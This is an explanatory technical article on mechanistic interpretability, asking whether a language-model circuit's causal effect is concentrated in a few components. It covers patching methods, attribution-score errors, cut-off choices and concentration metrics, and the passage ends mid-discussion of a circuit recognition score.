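# Whether a Circuit's Causal Effect Is Concentrated in a Few of Its Components

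## What the question asks, and the methods it presupposes

Circuit analysis is a method of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks through their internal parts. An analyst picks one narrow behaviour of a language model, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and looks for the parts of the network that produce it. The result is usually a list of dozens of attention heads or hundreds of connections. The question is how the circuit's causal effect is divided among these components. A few may account for nearly all of it, or it may be spread so evenly or redundantly that removing any one component changes almost nothing. The answer determines how much of the circuit someone has to understand before claiming to understand the behaviour, and it can depend on how the effect is measured.

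### The model as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, represents each token of a prompt (a word or part of one) as a vector and updates that vector layer by layer. A layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs take the vector as input and add their output to it, so at any depth it is the sum of the initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into logits, one score for each possible next token, and computes the probabilities from them.

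A component is any part of the model that an analyst can intervene on separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a learned feature. An edge is a connection from one component's output to a later component's input. Since all components write to the same stream, each has an edge to almost every later component, and edges far outnumber components. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes how to intervene on a single edge by subtracting the earlier component's output from the input of one later component, adding that earlier component's output on another prompt, and leaving every other path unchanged.

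A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, a set of components or edges that someone claims carries out one behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-known examples, a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The analyst chooses the unit, and this choice determines how fine-grained the attribution will be (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). An effect that is concentrated in one component when the components are whole layers may be spread over hundreds when they are neurons.

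### Patching between two prompts

The circuit of Wang and colleagues performs indirect object identification: given a sentence with two names, the model should continue with the name of the person who receives something. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses this pair of prompts:

- clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" (correct answer: Mary)
- corrupted: the same sentence, except that Mary gives the bag (correct answer: John)

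The measured output is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's mean logit difference was 3.56 in favour of the correct name, and that the model ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time.

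Activation patching replaces a component's value on one prompt with its value on the other and measures how the output changes. The two prompts have almost everything in common, including being in English and calling for a name next. Components that handle only these shared features have much the same value on both prompts, so swapping them has little effect. Patching therefore detects only the components that handle the differences between the prompts. A different corrupted prompt, such as one with three unrelated names, reveals other components, so a finding that few components matter always applies to one particular contrast. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

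The choice of output measure also affects how concentrated an effect appears. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference because it is roughly linear in what components write to the residual stream, and because anything that raises the logits of both names equally cancels out. Accuracy has neither property. When many components each contribute a little to the answer, accuracy can make one of them look like the only one that matters because its contribution moved the answer across the threshold. Probability has a milder form of the same fault, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. It too can therefore show concentration that the logit difference would not.

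### What each formula measures

Let *x* be the clean prompt, *x′* the corrupted one, and *m* the logit difference. For a set *S* of components, write *m(x | S ← x′)* for the logit difference when the model runs on *x* while *S* keeps its values from *x′*. There are two directions in which to patch:

$$\text{noising: } N(S) = m(x) - m(x \mid S \leftarrow x')$$

$$\text{denoising: } D(S) = m(x' \mid S \leftarrow x) - m(x')$$

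Noising measures necessity, how much of the behaviour disappears when *S* takes corrupted values. Denoising measures sufficiency, how much of the behaviour returns when *S* alone takes clean ones. Dividing either by the gap *m(x) − m(x′)* gives a share of the behaviour, and in practice analysts average over many prompt pairs. (Kramár and colleagues write the noising effect with the opposite sign and then take its magnitude.)

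Noising and denoising the same component can lead to different conclusions about whether it matters. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy circuit in which components A and B feed a third, C, which alone connects to the output. If C needs both inputs, noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one of them doesn't restore it, because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one input, denoising either A or B restores the behaviour, but noising only one of them doesn't break it, because the other still provides the input C needs. In this second case, noising components one at a time suggests that neither A nor B matters, though the model needs at least one of them.

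Denoising can also miss earlier components of a circuit. In another of their toy examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into the answer. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's output. Noising finds both the head and the neuron. In general, denoising recovers only a cross-section of the circuit, so an analyst who relies on it may attribute the effects of several earlier components to one late component.

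Neither formula distinguishes a patch that redirects the model to the other name from one that only does damage. With the symmetric pair above, the logit difference ranges from some positive value to roughly its negative. A patch that erases the information about names and leaves the model undecided therefore brings the difference near zero, which scores about half the gap in either direction. A middling score is worth checking against the separate logits of the two names before trusting it.

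Exact patching needs one forward pass per component per prompt pair. That is affordable for 144 heads. It is hopeless for the 2.7 billion neuron nodes that Kramár and colleagues count in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. First-order attribution, or attribution patching, replaces the exact effect with a linear estimate. For a component *n* with value *n(x)* on the clean prompt and *n(x′)* on the corrupted one, the estimate of the noising effect is

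$$A(n) = \big(n(x) - n(x')\big) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\Big|_{x}$$

that is, the change in activation times the gradient of the logit difference. Taking the gradient at *x′* instead gives the estimate for denoising, the version Nanda introduced. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the scores of all components at once. By Nanda's rough count this is a 30,000-fold saving when patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

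The score takes the effect of an infinitesimal step towards the other prompt and extends it linearly to the full step, so it leaves out curvature. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) breaks the error down into a quadratic term, which takes a moderate amount of compute to calculate, and a cubic remainder, and warns that the estimate becomes unreliable where strong nonlinearities lie downstream. The error can also be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the test error on GPT-2. If any of those four is among the important components, a ranking that is nearly right everywhere else can still misplace it. The estimate also varies one component while holding the others fixed, so it omits interactions between components. Nanda and Kramár and colleagues both recommend using it as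 a first filter, then patching the top-scoring components exactly. The filter returns a candidate circuit whose components' scores are still estimates.

Faithfulness is the usual test of a whole circuit. For a circuit *C* in a model *M*, Mueller and colleagues define it as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m(C)* is the logit difference after replacing the values of everything outside *C*, and *m(∅)* the logit difference after replacing everything. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's logit difference, and 0 that it recovers none of it. This is not the same experiment as denoising *C*. Denoising freezes the circuit at its clean values and lets the rest of the model recompute. A faithfulness test freezes the rest and makes the circuit do its own computing from the input onward, so a late component cannot borrow the work of earlier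 ones outside the circuit.

Published faithfulness values need careful comparison because studies compute them differently. Wang and colleagues used the difference between the model's score and the circuit's, not a ratio. They replaced the values of excluded heads with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names, and their circuit fell short of the model by 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56. Mueller and colleagues instead used replacement values from one specific corrupted input. They also observe that researchers use "faithfulness" for two aims, finding the components that help performance and finding all those that affect it in either direction. On a ratio measure, a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer can score above 1. Such a circuit suits the first aim but not the second, because it omits components that affect performance.

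Faithfulness measures what the circuit can do when the rest of the model contributes nothing specific to the prompt. It does not measure how much the intact model depends on the circuit, because, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out, components elsewhere may compensate when the circuit is removed. These are called backup components, and the completeness criterion is partly meant to detect them. Faithfulness is also a single number for the whole circuit, so two circuits of 26 heads can both score 0.87 even if four heads account for nearly all of the effect in one and all 26 contribute about equally in the other.

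### Sparsity, concentration and convergence

People who say that "a few components" explain a behaviour may be making any of three claims.

Sparsity is the claim that few of the whole model's components matter. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) aims for a circuit *C* that passes the tests and has far fewer nodes than the model *M*, |*C*| ≪ |*M*|. Because sparsity is relative to the model's size, a sparse circuit can still be enormous. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that *GKnow* (2026) examined for gender bias and factual gender, a circuit of 10,000 edges contains under 1% of all edges but is still too large for anyone to inspect edge by edge. Random controls also bear on sparsity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit ranked at the top of its comparison. This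 is good evidence that the selection found something, but it doesn't show how the effect is divided among the selected edges.

The main question here is whether only a few members of an already selected circuit *C* matter. Call the members that carry most of the circuit's measured effect under the chosen intervention the effective subset *K*. The effect is concentrated if |*K*| ≪ |*C*|. Sparsity does not guarantee concentration. The way people build circuits does not rule it out either, because Heimersheim and Nanda remark that researchers typically claim to have found a sufficient set of components, not the smallest one. A candidate circuit may well include components that contribute little, but it may also include none.

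Convergence is the claim that different interventions identify the same few components. It tests the other two claims, especially concentration. Noising might identify one small subset and denoising another, as in the toy circuits, and each result would look like concentration on its own. Entire circuits can differ in the same way. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines "strong" non-uniqueness as two circuits for the same task each keeping the model's performance to within a small tolerance while sharing few edges. When subsets differ like this, the phrase "the components that matter" is ambiguous unless the writer names the intervention.

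### The first observations

The earliest evidence concerned sparsity. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2 with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They computed *y*, the probability of an anti-stereotypical continuation divided by that of a stereotypical one. Then, without changing the sentence, they gave an attention head the weights it would have had with "he" in place of "she", and recorded the proportional change in the ratio, *y*(patched)/*y*(original) − 1, averaged over sentences. They measured this indirect effect by what is now called activation patching, with attention weights as the patched values.

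Vig and colleagues found that intervening on ten heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144 at once. The first six heads selected by a greedy search came from layers 4 and 5. A randomly initialised model showed no such pattern. Most heads contributed little and many reduced the effect, so the total for all 144 is a net figure. A tiny fraction of neurons also sufficed, but those were mostly in the embedding and first hidden layer instead of the middle of the network. When the intervention compared stereotyped professions with a gender-neutral "they", the neuron effects in GPT-2 medium were spread much more evenly across the layers.

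Three years later, Lieberum and colleagues applied the same sort of analysis to how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. They first measured the direct effect of each head and MLP, which is what it adds to the correct letter's logit through the residual stream without passing through any later component. Over 128 prompts, a few nodes had moderately high direct effects and a long tail had small ones. Forty-five nodes (32 heads and 13 MLPs) made up 80% of the sum of the positive direct effects. Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 heads, so these nodes are under 1% of its heads and MLPs. Patching all 45 together from a prompt with a different answer recovered most of the model's loss and accuracy on the chosen topics.

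This is again strong evidence of sparsity, in a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. The evidence for concentration is less clear. A few moderate values and a long tail are less concentrated than ten heads out of 144, and direct effect was an imperfect guide to causal importance. When Lieberum and colleagues patched the 45 nodes one at a time, the total effect followed the direct effect "only somewhat". The two nodes with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and one head in layer 24 had a very large total effect that ran mainly through later heads. The joint patch was also a denoising experiment, which they say finds a cross-section of the circuit. It showed that the 45 nodes together suffice for most of the performance, but not how many of them could be left out.

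## Choosing the candidate circuit and checking its attribution scores

The Chinchilla list has 45 nodes because the researchers stopped at 80% of the summed positive direct effects. Had they stopped at 60% or 95%, any later claim about "most of the circuit's effect" would have referred to a different circuit. An effective subset is always a subset of a candidate circuit that an analyst chose. The analyst usually scores every component or edge with a fast estimate, keeps those above a cut-off, and then patches them to measure their effects exactly. Mistakes at any of these steps can make an effect look more or less concentrated than it is.

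### Scoring edges with gradients

The first-order formula for components needs one change to work for edges. For an edge from component *u* to a later component *v*, edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in *u*'s output by the gradient of the logit difference at *v*'s input:

$$A(u \to v) = \big(u(x) - u(x')\big) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v_{\text{in}}}\Big|_{x}$$

Taking the gradient at *v*'s input limits the estimate to what *u* contributes through *v*. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*), so measuring each edge's effect by patching it on 1,000 prompt pairs would take over 32 million forward passes. EAP scores all the edges with the same number of forward and backward passes as attribution patching of components.

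EAP uses the gradient at the clean prompt only, so it underestimates a component's effect when the output has saturated there. Suppose the logit difference follows tanh(*a*), a curve that is steep near 0 and almost flat beyond 3, and that the activation *a* is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value lowers the logit difference by 1.00. The slope at 4 is about 0.0013, so EAP estimates a drop of 4 × 0.0013, or about 0.005. The component would rank near the bottom even though it accounts for the whole effect.

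Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over *K* points between the two prompts:

$$A_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = \big(u(x) - u(x')\big) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v_{\text{in}}}\Big|_{x' + \frac{k}{K}(x - x')}$$

The points in between are blends of the two prompts' token embeddings, since no real sentence lies halfway between two others. Hanna and colleagues use five points. In the tanh example, if *a* moves in proportion to the blend, this gives an estimate of 0.60, which is over a hundred times the EAP score but still too low, because two-thirds of the rise happens before the first point. EAP-IG also works with measures such as the divergence between the patched and the original output distributions. EAP would score every edge at zero on that measure, because the divergence is at its minimum on the clean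 prompt and its gradient there is zero.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits, though circuits built from exact patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both. One remaining weakness of EAP-IG is that it multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, as if the activation changed evenly between the prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply each step's gradient by the change in activation during that step, a quantity called conductance. They prove that when the output is a simple sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches in the order of their exact patching effects, which EAP-IG does not guarantee. A transformer is not a simple sum of branches, so the proof shows only that conductance meets a minimum requirement, not that it is accurate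 for transformers.

### How far the scores depart from exact effects

*When Attribution Patching Lies* compares attribution scores with exact patching in 14 combinations of model and task. Its main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For ordinary attribution patching, this error ranged from 7% in Gemma-2-2B, on a task about comparing years, to 69% in Pythia-410M, on factual recall. The components with the largest effects are the most likely to form an effective subset, so errors this large could change the answer.

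The same paper traces most of the error to the nonlinearities downstream. One might expect a neuron's own activation function to be the culprit, but the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.04). Correcting the scores with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%. The correction that works adds the missing quadratic term, computed from the network's curvature. If a patch moves an activation by *δ*, the corrected estimate of the change in *m* is

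$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *m* with respect to that activation. Computing *H* in full is unnecessary, because one additional backward pass gives the product *Hδ*.

A large second term relative to the first also suggests that a score may be inaccurate. On Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the scores that were wrong by more than half. This flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged scores were that wrong. The false alarms matter little if the analyst is going to patch the flagged components exactly anyway.

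How much the correction helps depends on the model and task. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, it cut the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps cut it to 3%. On the same task in Pythia-410M, the single-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, and five steps brought it down to only 18%. On factual recall in that model, five steps left an error of 64%, so exact patching is still necessary.

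Underestimating a component's effect is worse than overestimating it, because exact re-testing will expose an overrated component but is never run on one that the cut-off has excluded. In GPT-2, for example, head 11 in layer 4, which helps detect that a name has occurred twice, ranks 7th by exact patching on the indirect-object task. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so an analyst who kept the top 20 heads would have missed it. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

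Finding such omissions requires measuring the exact effect of every component, including those that attribution ranked low. Dhawan (2026) did this in *FlyHack*, using a recurrent network small enough to make it feasible. The network models the fruit fly's visual system, and its wiring comes from maps of the fly's brain, with 604 classes of connection between cell types. Dhawan intervened on each class separately in ten trained versions of the network, for two behaviours each, which gave 20 complete rankings to compare with attribution.

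Dhawan counted a connection as missed if it was in the true top 20 but outside attribution's top 40. EAP missed 72 of the 400 entries in the 20 true top-20 lists, and integrated gradients missed 127. Inhibitory connections made up 50% of EAP's misses and 44% of those from integrated gradients. This roughly matches their 43–46% share of the true top 20s, so the misses give little sign that attribution is particularly bad at finding inhibition.

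Integrated gradients did worse than plain EAP here, possibly because Dhawan's version changes all 604 connections together along its path, whereas the exact test changes one at a time. The advantage of EAP-IG in language models therefore need not carry over to every use of integrated gradients.

The choice of replacement value mattered even more. Some of Dhawan's EAP scores estimated the effect of deleting a connection, and others estimated the effect of replacing its signal with an average from other stimuli. When the exact test used the average, the rank correlation with exact effects was 0.126 for the deletion scores and 0.872 for the average-replacement scores. The mismatch had less effect on which connections ranked in the top 20. EAP's top 20 contained about 10 of the true top 20 with mismatched scores and 13 with matched ones. Mismatched scores can therefore be tolerable for choosing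 candidates even when they are useless for calculating what share of the effect the top few carry.

A bad replacement value can make a circuit's effect look more concentrated than it is. When Dhawan replaced signals with their averages over the same stimulus, in 16 of 20 cases a search found a small set of connections that reproduced the behaviour, with a median size of 4.5. Only three of those 16 sets contained any path from the light receptors to the output. The small sets worked because the replacement values outside them still carried information about the stimulus. When Dhawan deleted the other connections instead, no search in any of the ten models found a set of 60 or fewer connections that reproduced the behaviour.

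### Where to put the cut-off

The simplest rule is to keep the *n* edges with the largest absolute scores. Using absolute scores retains edges that work against the right answer. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits by adding edges with a greedy search. They then removed dead ends, because an edge whose source receives only corrupted inputs contributes nothing, however high its score. They looked for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges that recovered at least 85% of its performance. These targets are conventions, and different ones give different circuits.

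Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, looked for the components behind code models' choice between Python and another language (Rust, C# or PHP). They studied five base models, giving 15 settings. In each setting, they ranked heads and MLPs by how much damage resulted from replacing their values with averages, and kept the top *k* as candidates. They then added candidates to the circuit greedily until transplanting the selected components had 90% of the effect of transplanting all the candidates. They counted a circuit as specific if it shifted the model towards the target language and beat 30 random sets of the same size, after correction for multiple tests.

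One of the 15 settings yielded a specific circuit with *k* = 12, and six did with *k* = 40. Only CodeLlama-7B on Rust yielded one at both values of *k*. Gradient error cannot explain the difference, because Kumar and colleagues ranked the candidates by actual interventions.

Even with the larger budget of *k* = 40, five of the six specific circuits had four components or fewer, while the sixth had 39. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on PHP, the search with 40 candidates found four components that moved the preference score by 1.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the circuit from the 12-candidate search moved it by −0.01. Some of those four had presumably ranked too low to enter the smaller search, which can easily happen when the ranking measures necessity and the final test measures sufficiency. An analyst who had stopped at 12 would have wrongly concluded that the preference was not localised in that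 model.

Kumar and colleagues recommend reporting results as a curve over budgets. Mueller and colleagues similarly compare methods by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and scoring the area under the curve or the curve's distance from 1. A study of concentration can check whether the same few components still rank highest when the budget doubles or triples.

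### Re-testing the survivors against a baseline

Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, applied the full screening procedure to Qwen3-14B, a model with 1,600 attention heads, as it assigned diagnosis codes to hospital records. The model writes each code, a letter followed by further characters, one token at a time, so every choice has a definite position in the text. At each of these positions, a backward pass gave every head a gradient score. Saha Roy then tested the top 40 heads, plus the 16 that ranked highest overall so far, by replacing each one's output with its average over the record. The gradient scores agreed only moderately with the exact scores from these tests, and for one kind of decision the exact scores changed the order of the top heads.

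Exact effects still need a baseline. Saha Roy ran the same procedure at positions in ordinary prose where the model was not choosing a code, using a random letter as the "correct" answer. At these null events, 309 heads had a significantly positive effect and 282 a significantly negative one after correction for multiple tests. Together, these are 37% of all heads. Removing a head slightly disturbs the output at almost any position, and with enough data, a small but consistent disturbance will differ significantly from zero.

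To correct for this, Saha Roy subtracted each head's average effect at null events from its effect at real decisions and ranked heads by the difference. Saha Roy also tested one half of the null events against the other half in this way, and no head was significant.

Subtraction also moves heads that matter everywhere towards the bottom of the ranking, even though the model still depends on them. Averaging out the 40 lowest-ranked heads removed 89% of the model's preference for the first letter of a code, while averaging out 40 random heads removed 4%. The corrected ranking identifies the heads specific to a decision, so someone who needs to know everything the decision depends on should keep the uncorrected effects as well.

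Patching one member at a time also omits interactions between members, just as attribution scores do, and no choice of baseline fixes this. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits selected by exact single-edge effects were not always the best. For the indirect-object task, these circuits' distance from perfect faithfulness, averaged over circuit sizes, was 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where EAP-IG achieved 0.03. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the exact method because it takes more compute, which may account for part of the gap.

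### Variation across prompts and samples

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an attribution score as a random variable that changes with the prompt. They computed exact edge effects in GPT-2 small separately for each prompt, and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

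Averaging over prompts helps with this. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of a tenth of the mean. But edges near the cut-off often have scores closer together than that, so they move in and out of the circuit from one sample to the next. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 resampled datasets from the same prompts and repeated the circuit search on each. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two circuits, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either, was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 to call a circuit stable.

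Their measure gives every edge the same weight, and they acknowledge that a stable core of edges might persist while the others change. This possibility matters most for concentration, because a candidate circuit with an overlap of 0.56 could still contain the same four dominant edges every time. Checking this requires counting how often each member of the proposed effective subset reappears across resamples, not just reporting the overlap of whole circuits.

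Better scoring removes some of the instability. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a larger set and found that circuits chosen with conductance scores overlapped across samples at least as much as those chosen with EAP-IG scores. Better scoring did not help with differences in wording. When they derived a circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task, the circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups.

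Méloux and colleagues report a smaller effect of wording, with an average overlap of 0.799 after paraphrasing. But they did not paraphrase the agreement task, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. Averaging can make an effect that is concentrated on every prompt look spread out. If half the prompts depend on one set of four heads and half on another, the averaged scores will show eight heads with half the effect each. Scoring each template separately before pooling them guards against this.

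Anyone who goes on to test a candidate circuit for concentration should therefore write down, before the test:

- the budget or threshold, with the top-ranked members at a smaller and a larger budget
- the scoring method, including the number of gradient steps, the rule for selecting edges, and which scores exact patching has since replaced
- the replacement values used for scoring and for exact tests, which should match
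- the prompts, with their templates, their corrupted versions and any null events
- the random seeds for sampling prompts and drawing random controls, with the number of resamples and how often each leading component reappeared

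## Measuring how concentrated the causal effect is

Suppose an analyst has patched every member of a candidate circuit exactly, so that each of its *n* members has a measured effect. Call the largest effect *s*₁, the next *s*₂, and so on. The most direct description of concentration is the share of the summed effect that the top *k* members hold:

$$R(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i}$$

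Lieberum and colleagues used a share of this kind when they stopped at 80% of the positive direct effects. The analyst has to choose either *k* or a target share, and neither has a natural value. The participation ratio avoids that choice:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2}$$

The ratio is 10 if ten members have equal effects and the rest have none, and *n* if all *n* members have equal effects. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to report their own internal activations. They use the ratio to count the "effective heads" behind this ability because a fixed threshold is hard to choose.

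Another measure is the fraction of components whose individual removal produces an effect above a set threshold. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) retrains models so that a behaviour runs through fewer edges, then counts the edges whose individual removal lowers accuracy by at least 5 points. The median fraction was between 2.5% and 15% in the retrained circuits, depending on the task, and 0% in circuits of matched accuracy from the original models. A fraction of zero can mean either that many edges each contribute a little, or that a few edges carry the whole effect but can substitute for one another, so that removing any one of them changes nothing.

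### Effects that fall as 1/rank

Suppose the nth-largest effect is 1/n of the largest, so the second is half the largest and the third is a third of it. The table compares a circuit that keeps the top 50 members with one that keeps the top 500.

| Measure | 50 members | 500 members |
|---|---|---|
| Share held by the top 5 | 51% | 34% |
| Share held by the top tenth | 51% | 66% |
| Members needed for 80% of the sum | 21 | 129 |
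| Participation ratio | 12.5 | 28 |
| Participation ratio divided by *n* | 25% | 5.6% |
| Members with at least a fifth of the largest effect | 5 (10%) | 5 (1%) |
| Gini coefficient | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The 50 largest effects are the same in both columns, so every difference comes from where the analyst put the cut-off. The smaller circuit is more concentrated by the share of the top 5, but the larger one is more concentrated by the share of the top tenth. A statement like "five heads carry half of the effect" therefore can't be interpreted without the cut-off that produced the circuit. The only figure here that doesn't depend on the cut-off is the count of members above a fixed threshold, as long as it is reported as a count and not as a fraction of the circuit.

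The Gini coefficient in the last row measures inequality. It is 0 when all effects are equal and approaches 1 when one member has all of the effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) applies it to patching effects and treats values above 0.6 as good concentration and values below 0.3 as no concentration. By that standard, the 500-member circuit has good concentration and the 50-member circuit falls just short. The coefficient also depends on how one scales the effects. In one of that paper's examples, it was 0.46 for the raw effects, 0.22 after dividing each effect by the number of dimensions in its subspace, and 0.52 after dividing by the variance.

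Real scores show the same dependence on size. Senthil Kumar computed participation ratios of attribution scores over all edges of a model, so they measure sparsity in the whole model. For the indirect-object task, the ratio was 51 in GPT-2 small, whose graph has 2,041 edges, and 1,018 in Qwen3-4B, whose graph has 43,993. These ratios are 2.5% and 2.3% of the edges, so relative to graph size, the scores are about equally spread out in the two models.

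Negative effects cause problems for all of these formulas except the threshold count. With effects of 3, 2 and −4, the sum is 1 and the participation ratio is 0.03, which makes no sense as a number of members. Taking absolute values fixes this and gives 2.8, but it also counts noise as effect. If the 50-member circuit gains 450 idle members whose estimates are each off by 1% of the largest effect, their absolute values sum to 4.5 times that effect, as much as the 50 real members together. The share of the top 5 drops from 51% to 25%, and the participation ratio rises from 12.5 to 48. It is safer to report positive and negative effects separately and to leave out members whose effects exact tests can't distinguish from zero.

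Measured concentration also depends on the direction of patching. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports attribution scores for one set of prompts in both directions. Most components scored near zero in both, but the denoising scores had a heavy positive tail reaching about 1.2, while the noising scores were roughly symmetric and mostly within 0.04 of zero. A single concentration figure for that behaviour would therefore need to specify the patching direction.

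### The curve of joint effect

Summing single effects assumes that they are additive, which is not always true. In the toy circuit where C needs only one of its two inputs, A and B, the single noising effects sum to 0% of the behaviour, although the joint effect is 100%. Under denoising, the single effects sum to 200% of the joint effect. Tang and colleagues warn of this overestimate when heads are redundant.

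The remedy is to patch subsets jointly. For a subset *S*ₖ of *k* members of the circuit *C*, with *N* the noising effect defined earlier, plot

$$J(k) = \frac{N(S_k)}{N(C)}$$

against *k*. The size of the effective subset is then the smallest *k* at which the curve reaches a stated level, such as 80%, and stays there. The curve need not rise steadily. It can pass 1 and come back down if members that work against the right answer enter late. One can draw the same kind of curve for denoising or faithfulness, and it may have a different shape.

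How one picks *S*ₖ affects the result. The top-*k* rule takes the *k* members with the largest individual effects. A greedy search instead adds, at each step, the member that most raises the joint effect of those already chosen. If two members do the same job and denoising either one restores it, the top-*k* rule takes both, while greedy search takes one and then looks for a member that adds a different effect. Greedy search can still fail under noising when two members matter only as a pair, because adding either one alone doesn't raise the joint effect. It also takes more runs. Ordering 50 members takes up to 1,275 patched runs per prompt pair and ordering 500 takes about 125,000, whereas the top-*k* rule needs one run per member for the ranking and one per point on the curve.

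*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the top-*k* and greedy rules with a gradient-based search for sets of attention heads that influence gender bias. At every subset size tested, the gradient-based sets had a larger joint effect than the top-*k* sets and about the same effect as the greedy ones. They also overlapped more with the greedy sets (0.64 on the overlap measure that Méloux and colleagues used) than with the top-*k* sets (0.44). A top-*k* curve can therefore make an effect look more spread out than it is, because a different set of the same number of heads can have a larger effect.

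### Removal, specificity and early recovery

*Slaying the Hydra* normalises the joint noising effect differently and calls the result "kill". Let *C*ₗ be the top *ℓ* components of a ranking and *P* the whole pool of components that the ranking covers, such as all of a model's attention heads. Then

$$\text{Kill}(\ell) = \frac{N(C_\ell)}{N(P)}$$

with both effects averaged over held-out prompt pairs. A value of 1 means that patching the circuit does as much damage as patching the entire pool. The only difference from *J* is the denominator. *J* describes how the effect is divided within the circuit, while kill also reveals whether the circuit accounts for the model's effect in the first place.

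A high kill score may only mean that the circuit contains something the model needs for everything. In GPT-2 small, patching the first-layer MLP alone removes the indirect-object behaviour and every other task in the paper's comparison. By the measures above, that would be a perfectly concentrated effect, in one component, and it would tell nobody how the model picks the right name. The "net" score subtracts the average damage to a set *T* of other tasks:

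$$\text{Net}(\ell) = \min\{1, \text{Kill}(\ell)\} - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\{0, \text{Kill}_j(\ell)\}$$

The cap at 1 prevents a circuit from scoring higher for doing more damage than the whole pool, and the floor at 0 prevents an improvement on one task from cancelling damage to another. In Qwen3-1.7B, rankings by signed EAP-IG scores matched the strongest methods on kill for four of five tasks, but their summary net scores were negative on three. The same heads repeatedly ranked at the top for different tasks. A net score depends on which other tasks the analyst includes, so a high score against four unrelated tasks is weaker evidence than a high score against a close variant of the target.

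Both kill and net give a curve over circuit sizes, as faithfulness does, and comparing methods usually means reducing each curve to one number. Mueller and colleagues average on a linear scale, where circuits with less than 1% of the pool make up 1% of the result. They call the area under the curve CPR and the curve's distance from 1 CMD. The circuit recognition score (CRS) from *Slaying the Hydra* averages on a logarithmic scale. For a curve *h* measured at sizes *ℓ*₁ to *ℓ*ⱼ,

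$$\text{CRS}(h) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j \min\{1, h(\ell_j)\}}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

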